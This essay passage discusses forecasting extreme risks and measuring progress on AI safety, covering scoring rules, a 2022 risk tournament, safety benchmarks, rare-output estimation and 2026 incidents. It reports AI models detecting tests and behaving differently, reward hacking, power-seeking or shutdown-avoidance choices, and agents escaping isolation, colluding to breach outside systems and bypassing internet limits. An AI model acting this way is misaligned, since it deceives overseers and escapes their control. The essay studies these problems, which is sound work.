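| Brier penalty, disaster | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Logarithmic penalty, no disaster | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic penalty, disaster | 4.6 | 6.9 |

Even after a disaster, the Brier score is almost the same for the two forecasters, while the logarithmic penalty is 50% larger for the second. A forecaster who had called the disaster impossible would get an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later forecasts could offset. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic score for extreme risks because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

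The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any scoring rule is enough to judge forecasts of very small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating very small risks.

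That conclusion is too strong, because the two forecasters being compared answer different sets of questions, and luck on the ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, the effect of the ordinary ones would cancel out. Fewer than 2,000 questions about events with a true chance below 1 percent would then be enough to distinguish the forecasters with the logarithmic score. That is still more than any tournament has asked, and none of them could be about extinction.

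A yes-or-no question also leaves out how bad an event would be. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish predictions that are either right or wrong from real exposures, where the loss can be of any size. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a pandemic will kill more than a million people gets the same credit whether it kills two million or 200 million, but a government preparing hospitals needs to know which. Taleb and Tetlock think rare, extreme events and errors in models affect exposures much more than they affect yes-or-no predictions.

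Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, wants institutions that can survive large shocks whether or not anyone predicted them. Tetlock replied that protecting against every conceivable shock would cost too much, so people have to choose which ones to prepare for, and that requires at least a rough idea of which are likelier. In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues answered that expert judgment fails to reflect extreme risks and that forecasting tournaments do not fit the methods statisticians use for such risks. One of these methods is extreme value theory, which estimates the chance of very large events from the pattern of smaller ones.

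The two sides disagree less about the evidence than this suggests. Tetlock and colleagues expect the advantage of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody has tested how fast. They also accept that it might take centuries to find out which forecasters judge extreme risks well. Extreme value theory is a better tool for floods, because engineers have records of many smaller floods, but a new technology may have no such records.

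Even skilled forecasting has limited value when an event is very rare. In a rough model by Tetlock and colleagues, superforecasters who want to catch 84 percent of real events have to accept false alarms in half of the cases where nothing happens. If a disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance, such an alarm would raise that chance only to about 1 in 600.

### Effects smaller than the noise

Most projects are too small to move a forecast. A grant that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, and might be an excellent use of money. But no forecaster would lower an estimate from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent because of it.

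A bigger panel would not solve this. If forecasters' estimates typically differ by about one percentage point, the average of 100 of them has a margin of error of about 0.1 points, which is a thousand times the effect of the grant. Shrinking that margin to one in a million would take 100 million forecasters. Asking the same people before and after the grant would remove much of the variation, but they would still round their answers.

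The wording of a question can change a forecast far more than any grant could. In a public survey run alongside a large forecasting tournament in 2022, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they were asked for percentages. Readers noticed this result in the report that accompanied the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An employee of the institute expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less, but no one in the discussion could cite a test of this.

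Funders can break a grant's tiny effect on a risk into larger parts. They might estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the grant leads to a new law, and expect the law to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction of one in a million. Forecasters can give meaningful estimates of both parts, and funders can at least check the first by seeing how often similar grants have changed the law.

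### Scoring forecasters against each other

Since nobody can wait until 2100 to reward a good forecast, Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person estimates the chance of, say, a nuclear war by 2100, and wins more money the closer the estimate is to the other team's median. The forecasters learn their scores within days. If they believe the other team is working hard to find the truth, their best way to match its median is to do the same.

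In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in June 2021 on questions that would have answers by the end of the month, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for coming closest to the real outcomes, and those in the second for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, the researchers drew the winners of the same prizes at random.

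On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which also covered people's stated uncertainty, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored against reality. The two groups spent about the same time on the task.

This is good evidence that people will work for a reciprocal reward, but weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction. A diligent person could find plenty of evidence on the study's questions. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so anyone trying to match them was indirectly trying to predict those outcomes. If the forecast were for 2100, nobody on either team would be scored on what actually happened.

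Without that link, the method could reward agreement instead of truth. Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters who win a prize if they all predict the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize.

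The proposed solution is to include at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious, and whose answer they can match only by doing the work. This also requires careful people to reach the same answer, which they often don't on existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters can also avoid the work by starting from the published median estimates of an earlier tournament and adjusting them slightly. Their answers would then move closer together even if they had learned nothing new.

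Forecasters may also leave out knowledge they think the other team lacks, such as an important article in an obscure language. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Large teams help less with an insight that only a specialist would recognise.

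Reciprocal scoring can also compare policies. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 11 policies and two combinations of them. They report that the teams converged on recommendations that still looked sensible in hindsight. But they warn that when teams predict the effects of policies that nobody adopts, agreement "is no guarantee of truth".

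### Questions with earlier answers

A forecast for 2100 is easier to check if it implies something about the next few years. Karger and colleagues therefore want forecasters to look for early-warning questions, whose answers will be known soon and will bear on the long-term risk. The questions should also differ, since three questions that always have the same answer provide only as much information as one.

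Good forecasting questions are hard to find because the most revealing events are usually the least likely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise estimates of the risk of human extinction, but Karger and colleagues put its chance, for illustration, below 1 in 100,000. They give a naval clash in the South China Sea that kills a few people a chance of 1 to 10 percent, but it would hardly change the estimates. The most useful questions are about events somewhere between these two.

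Conditional trees organise this search. Forecasters start with a long-term outcome and ask which near-term event would most change their estimate of it. They then estimate the outcome twice, once supposing that the event happens and once supposing that it doesn't, and can split each branch again with another question. To compare possible questions, Karger and colleagues use what they call the evidence ratio:

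(average forecast if the event happens − average forecast if it does not) / typical disagreement within each branch

The top line ignores the sign, and a small constant is added to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a panel is forecasting nuclear war by 2050 and considers whether American and Chinese forces will fight each other before 2030:

1. If they fight, the average forecast is 12 percent, and forecasters typically differ from it by 3 points.
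2. If they don't, the average is 4 percent, and forecasters typically differ from it by 1 point.
3. The evidence ratio is (12 − 4) / 2 = 4.

A question about who will win a baseball championship would have a ratio near zero. But the ratio leaves out how likely the event is. If the panel gives the fighting a 5 percent chance, its present forecast is (0.05 × 12) + (0.95 × 4), or 4.4 percent. There will probably be no fighting, and the forecast will then fall by only 0.4 points, to 4 percent. So even a very good question will probably change the forecast little.

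The ratio also measures what would change forecasters' minds, and they could be wrong about that. However, they have to commit in advance, so if the fighting starts and someone who promised to move to 12 percent stays at 4, everyone can ask why. Readers can also compare the forecasters' reasons with what happened.

Karger and colleagues propose scoring those reasons too. One team writes an explanation, members of the other team read it and may revise their forecasts, and the writers earn points if the revisions bring the forecasts closer to the truth. Under the Brier score, the points equal the reader's penalty before the revision minus the penalty after it. If a reader moves from 40 to 60 percent and the event happens, the writers gain 0.6² − 0.4², or 0.20 points. If it doesn't happen, they lose 0.20. Writers therefore lose points when their explanation is persuasive but misleading, though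 again only on questions whose outcomes are known.

Karger and colleagues suggest that these methods together could roughly double the benefit of expert advice. In their example, ordinary advice cuts a 10 percent extinction risk to 8 percent, and advice improved by all the methods cuts it to 5.7 percent. They describe these figures as guesswork.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, tried several of these ideas between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. These were some of the median estimates for the period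 to 2100:

| | Superforecasters | Experts in the relevant field |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading each other. Those who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement may have been about how fragile the world is in general.

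The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 percent had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and about half the experts dropped out before the end. Experts willing to spend months of their spare time discussing extinction probably take the danger more seriously than most of their colleagues do.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, for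 example by expecting clean hydrogen to become cheaper than it did.

Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public but didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend formula either.

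The most important result for long-term forecasts was that accuracy on these 38 questions had no clear relationship with estimates of long-term risk, with all the correlations close to zero. If the most accurate people had all been much more worried than the rest, or much less, others would have had a reason to move towards their view.

Short-term skill may still be relevant to judging long-term risk. Only 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and several of those were about closely related AI tests. The most and least accurate groups of participants also differed little in accuracy, which makes it hard to tell what more skilled people believe. More questions will have answers in 2030, and they may distinguish the participants' skill more clearly.

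Reciprocal scoring gave a clearer result. The people who best predicted other participants' forecasts also gave lower estimates of every risk. If this skill is a good sign of judgment, the result favours the lower estimates. But outcomes so far do not support them over the higher ones. People whose own views are near the middle of the group may also simply find the group easier to predict.

### Should governments use these numbers?

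Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction from AI. They point out that there are no comparable past cases and no accepted theory of how AI will develop and how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can support only with a good record on other questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record isn't enough here, for the same reasons that small probabilities are hard to score. They also found no quantitative models behind the tournament's estimates, only speculation that anyone might offer. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor say these estimates differ by at least a factor of 100.

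They suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up, because underestimating a rare event can hurt a forecaster's score far more than overestimating it. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent does best by reporting the average, about 0.5 percent. But that is also the correct probability for someone with those beliefs, so such a high answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

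Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a forecast of 3 percent is not such a reason. This argument does not depend on the estimates being too high. It is strong when a burdensome restriction depends on a particular number, but weaker for precautions that impose little burden. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

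Tetlock's reply to Taleb applies here too, since officials who choose which dangers deserve money are judging how likely those dangers are. If they keep that judgment to themselves, nobody can question it. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgment of likelihood when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay objected that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would make things worse.

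Forecasts can also be useful without a reliable estimate of the final risk. If one group puts the risk of extinction at 3 percent and another at 0.38 percent, researchers can ask what each expects to see before 2030 and look for events that would bring their estimates closer together. Narayanan and Kapoor support such near-term forecasts, including forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and spending, though they warn that the tests forecasters use are often poor measures of practical effects. The two sides therefore agree more about what to forecast than about whether anyone should publish an estimate of extinction risk.

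*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests using forecasts to decide which situations to plan for. The report, which language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, points out that officials who learn that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still know little about whether anything they do would change it.

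### When a warning prevents the disaster

A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it. Suppose forecasters warn that a new virus has a 30 percent chance of causing a large epidemic. Officials trace and isolate the first patients, which cuts the chance to 3 percent, and no epidemic follows. The forecasters get a Brier penalty of 0.09, while someone who had said 3 percent from the start gets only 0.0009, even though that forecast would have given officials no reason to act.

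Sometimes no single forecast can be correct, because the forecast changes what officials do. Suppose a disaster has a 30 percent chance of happening if officials do nothing and a 3 percent chance if they act, and they act only when the forecast is above 10 percent. A forecast of 30 percent will lead them to act, which lowers the chance to 3 percent. But if forecasters anticipate this and publish 3 percent, officials will do nothing and the chance will stay at 30 percent.

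The forecasters can solve this problem by making two conditional forecasts, for example that the chance is 30 percent if officials do nothing and 3 percent if they trace patients. Both can be true whatever officials decide, and the difference between them is the estimated benefit of acting.

But an ordinary conditional forecast can also make a good policy look harmful, because governments tend to act when things are already bad. Karger, Monrad and colleagues make this point about mask mandates. Suppose a mandate cuts deaths by a fifth, and a mild and a severe wave of infection are equally likely:

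| | Mild wave | Severe wave |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| Chance that the government imposes one | 10% | 90% |

If there is a mandate, the wave is probably severe, and the expected number of deaths is (0.1 × 80,000) + (0.9 × 400,000), or 368,000. If there is no mandate, the wave is probably mild, and the expected number is (0.9 × 100,000) + (0.1 × 500,000), or 140,000. Someone who compared these two correct forecasts would wrongly conclude that mandates more than double the number of deaths.

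Karger and colleagues therefore ask forecasters to suppose that the government imposes the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This removes the confusion, but in most cases nobody will see the result, so organisers have to fall back on reciprocal scoring. Even when a government adopts the policy, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Forecasters also need to agree on what would happen without the intervention. For an asteroid, they can calculate the path it will take if nobody pushes it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that AI has no such clear baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them. Two forecasters could therefore give different estimates of a safety policy's effect because they disagree about what companies would do anyway.

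## Can progress against catastrophic AI risk be measured?

The methods that work for reactors and asteroids are harder to apply to AI. The feared catastrophes include people using AI to build weapons and AI systems escaping human control, and neither has a record from which to estimate a base rate. AI also changes so fast that test results soon go out of date. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released four models in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. Testing can also change the result, because AI models sometimes infer that they are being tested and then behave differently (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

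### Four reasons to doubt a good test result

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, described the difficulty early on in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He wished that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Carmakers crash test cars and try them on quiet roads, and if a fault still gets through, it usually causes a handful of accidents and a recall. He gave four reasons why a good result in an AI test might be less reassuring:

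| Karnofsky's name for it | The worry | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| The Lance Armstrong problem | A system may only appear to behave well, as the cyclist seemed clean while he was winning the Tour de France on banned drugs | Partly borne out, since models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently |
| The King Lear problem | A system may behave well under human control and badly once it has power, like the daughters who inherited Lear's kingdom | Untested, since people have not handed over control |
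| The lab mice problem | The systems of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers most wanted to study | True then, but much less so now |
| The first contact problem | Methods that work on human-like systems may fail on far more capable ones | Still open |

The Lance Armstrong problem is serious because a fall in detected deception can mean either that an AI system deceives less or that it hides its deception better. Suppose a system acts deceptively in 100 of 1,000 tests and its developers catch half of those cases, so they see 50. After they change its training, they see only 5. The system may now deceive in 10 tests, with the developers still catching half, or it may still deceive in 100 but so skilfully that they catch only 1 in 20. Evidence that models recognise tests confirms that test results can mislead, though it does not by itself show that a model is hiding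 a plan.

Karnofsky expected the lab mice problem to be temporary, but he worried that by the time it ended, companies might be moving too fast to make good use of the chance. Researchers can now study misbehaviour in systems that the public uses every day. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, including deceiving users about tool use.

### If the risk is neither small nor distant

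The five-step argument is about rare, distant risks, and many AI researchers think catastrophic AI risk is neither rare nor distant. If the more worried AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament are right, efforts to reduce the risk are much easier to justify. A programme that cut the chance of extinction over the next twenty years from 10 percent to 5 percent would save 400 million people on average, so it could be worth funding even on weak evidence that it worked.

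Even with a larger risk, outcomes would provide little evidence of whether the programme had worked. Twenty years without extinction would be only 1.06 times as likely if it had worked as if it had failed (0.95 / 0.90). That is about as much evidence as a century without the event provided in the earlier example, where the risk was 1 in 1,000 a year.

People who give a high estimate of the risk should usually expect warning signs, such as AI systems getting around the controls on them. If few appeared as AI grew more capable, that would count against the estimate, unless they had said beforehand that the danger would arrive suddenly. But if the danger is close, researchers have less time to find out which of their proxies work.

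### Which part of the risk does a proxy cover?

An AI catastrophe would require several things to go wrong:

1. An AI system becomes capable of causing one.
2. Someone uses the system that way, or it acts that way without anyone asking.
3. The safeguards around it fail.
4. People fail to contain the damage or recover from it.

Capability tests concern the first step, and behavioral tests mostly concern the second. Neither covers recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that researchers could study recovery by asking how likely people would be to withstand a specified disruption.

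Progress on one step can coincide with a setback on another. If there is a 20 percent chance that AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance that it then causes one, the total risk is 2 percent. If safety researchers halve the second number to 5 percent while other researchers make AI more powerful and double the first to 40 percent, the total is still 2 percent. The safety work does a great deal of good, because the risk would otherwise have risen to 4 percent, even though the total has not fallen.

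### Capability thresholds

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that require stricter precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's policy. That version placed the general-purpose models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or showed a basic ability to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic promised to test for these capabilities each time the computing power used to train a model grew fourfold.

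Thresholds like these have a clear causal link to the risk, since a model that cannot help anyone make a weapon is not dangerous in that way. But crossing one shows only that the danger has grown, not whether the new precautions work, so thresholds are more useful for deciding when to act than for measuring progress. For example, OpenAI decided in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and Axios (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities.

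Kasirzadeh found six problems with the Anthropic policy:

- It considered models one at a time, although several models that are each below the threshold could be dangerous together.
- It counted only disasters that a model caused directly, which left out indirect harm such as an arms race between countries.
- It had not yet defined the highest levels.
- It defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without justifying those figures.
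- It relied on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and no team can try every input.
- It lacked a way to hold the company responsible for rating a model too low.

The last problem leaves room for the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, because a company that grades its own models has a reason to grade them generously. A threshold also reduces the risk only if people act when it is crossed. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

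### A measure that reached its ceiling

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and the later Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

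In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When a model can do most of the longest tasks in a test, the results can't distinguish a true horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

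METR could add longer tasks, but someone would have to time people doing them. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 160 hours would require 24,000 hours of work, or about 12 years for one full-time worker. Models might also soon outgrow the longer tasks. Anthropic (June 2026) estimated in *When AI builds itself* that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months, which would take them from 16 hours to 160 in about 13 months.

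The time horizon therefore became imprecise for the most capable models, which matter most for catastrophic risk. Because METR announced the limit, readers know not to mistake a flat line for a halt in progress. Even a perfect measure of time horizons would show only what models can do, and the same ability might help defenders as much as attackers.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know whether scores on safety benchmarks go up simply because models become more capable. They worked as follows:

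1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning.
2. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine these into one capability score for each model. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

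MT-Bench, which is designed to rate conversations as people would, had a 79 percent correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, had a 62 percent correlation. For comparison, the general-ability benchmarks averaged about 68 percent. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could build a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

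A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something useful, since a model that makes fewer mistakes may be safer to rely on. But its score can't show whether safety work has achieved more than a bigger model would have anyway. These two benchmarks are also easy to criticize, because few people would judge catastrophic risk by which chatbot users prefer. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is good.

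Newer evidence is more encouraging. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines safety benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The link between capability and misalignment scores was weaker in a larger group of models. Among models from the same organisation, the average correlation with capability was −0.14 for misalignment and 0.26 for resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Models of similar capability from different organisations also had different safety scores. This suggests that the scores depend on what developers do as well as on how capable their models are.

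The meaning of the scores is less clear. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those with the same capability label tend to rank models similarly, while those with the same safety label do not. The safety benchmarks may still be well made, because "safety" may cover several different things.

The same problem can arise within one benchmark. HarmBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that several underlying traits predict the models' responses far better than one does. This makes the benchmark's score hard to interpret, because two models could score the same even if one refused to help with weapons but helped with hacking and the other did the reverse.

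*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68 percent of the safety benchmarks it reviews test only a single exchange with a model, although real tasks often take many steps. It also notes that nobody has calibrated the scores against real-world harm. Doctors could compare heartbeats with deaths, but developers have no similar data to show whether a ten-point gain on a safety benchmark means less harm.

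### Checking predictions after release

For common kinds of misbehaviour, developers can make that comparison. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use:

1. They took real conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. They had the new model write the next reply.
3. They used another AI model to look for misbehaviour in the replies, and treated its rate as their prediction.
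4. After the new model's release, they measured the rate in real conversations in the same way.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where it could be compared with a standard set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92 percent of the time and the prompts were right 54 percent of the time. Models also recognised the simulation as a test about as rarely as they mistook real conversations for tests, which reduces the Lance Armstrong problem.

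The predictions of exact rates were less impressive, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which is when a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They think most of their large errors arose because the simulated tools did not work exactly like the real ones.

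They could find and investigate these errors because they saw what happened after release. The method gives much less information about very rare behaviour. By the rule of three, finding no examples in 100,000 replies rules out only rates above 3 in 100,000. A behaviour that occurs once in a million replies would probably not appear in that sample, but would appear about 1,000 times in a billion replies.

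### Predicting the worst of a million queries

Researchers can sometimes estimate the chance of a behaviour that has never appeared in their tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extreme value theory, which engineers use for floods, to AI models. Someone who asks a model a dangerous question once learns only whether it refused. But the model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that it nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measured that chance, p, for many questions:

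1. They had an AI model write a large number of queries of one type, such as requests for instructions to make a dangerous chemical.
2. They calculated p for each query, either from the probabilities that the model gives to each word or by asking the same question many times.
3. They took the ten queries with the highest p and converted each value to a score, −log(−log p).
4. They fitted a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extended it to the number expected after release.

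In practice, the line means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log p by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
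|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, yet the forecast would predict harmful answers at a larger scale. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, and their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model seem safer than it is.

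They also tested whether different instructions would lead a model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were fairly accurate there too, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not show how it would act in real situations.

The method works only if queries after release are of the same kind as those in the test, but a determined attacker will try new ones. A forecast based on ten queries also depends on which queries the test happened to include. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts at most a thousandfold, but a widely used model may answer billions of queries a day. Researchers also have to know which behaviour to look for.

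### Looking for danger inside the model

Jones and colleagues' method still needs queries with some measurable chance of a bad answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of a catastrophic action by studying the signals inside the model, without finding any input that leads to such an action. In its example, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal signals are all strong at once, and each is strong for 1 percent of inputs. If the signals are independent, the chance is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling.

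As with a reactor's backup generators, the multiplication is wrong if the signals share a cause. The Center gives an example in which one part of a model calculates a value, and a later part repeats the calculation and checks that the results match. They always match, but an estimate that treats them as unrelated coin tosses would put the chance at only 50 percent.

The idea might expose a system that behaves well only during tests. Such a system would probably mistake a test for the real world occasionally, perhaps once in a trillion tests, so a good enough estimate would give it a higher chance of acting catastrophically than an honest system. However, the estimate would miss a system waiting for a signal its testers did not know about. The proposal also requires a program that can reliably recognise catastrophic actions, which the Center did not know how to build.

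At the time, the Center's methods had not beaten an older technique called importance sampling, in which researchers make the rare event common and then correct for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only to prompts that contain a certain phrase, which appears in one prompt in a million. Researchers can write 1,000 prompts, half of them with the phrase, and might get 100 harmful answers, a rate of 10 percent. They used the phrase 500,000 times as often as ordinary users do, so they divide by 500,000 and estimate a true rate of 1 in 5 million. But if a second phrase they don't know about has the same effect, their estimate will be too low.

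Wu and Hilton (2024) compared the two approaches on very small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They first ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true chance of particular outputs, and chose outputs with chances between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate those chances. Importance sampling generally did best, and both approaches did better than ordinary random sampling.

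Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, which could be dangerously reassuring. The main method based on internal signals tends to overestimate it. They developed a third method, which divides a rare event into stages. If a model has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each of five stages on the way to a bad output, the total chance is 1 in 100,000. This method often did better, but not when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, as someone worried about a catastrophe might. The models they tested were also very small.

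Other researchers have moved to larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a form of importance sampling that uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model to produce harmful answers more often. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 12 models for a rare tendency to use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied widely with the prompts the researchers assumed people would send. An estimate for a rare behaviour therefore applies to a model with a particular set of users and may not hold when the users change.

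### Near misses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

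These were near misses, as reactor engineers use the term. AI systems got past their safeguards and acted on outside computers without permission, but no catastrophe followed. The 700 agents were in the same test and could communicate with each other, so in estimates of how often containment fails, they are closer to one event than to 700, like the three reactors at Fukushima.

The companies treated the incidents as failures, unlike NASA's managers before the Challenger accident. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic (August 2026) wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Both later promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

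In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. The incident was useful feedback because it showed that the earlier changes had not closed every gap.

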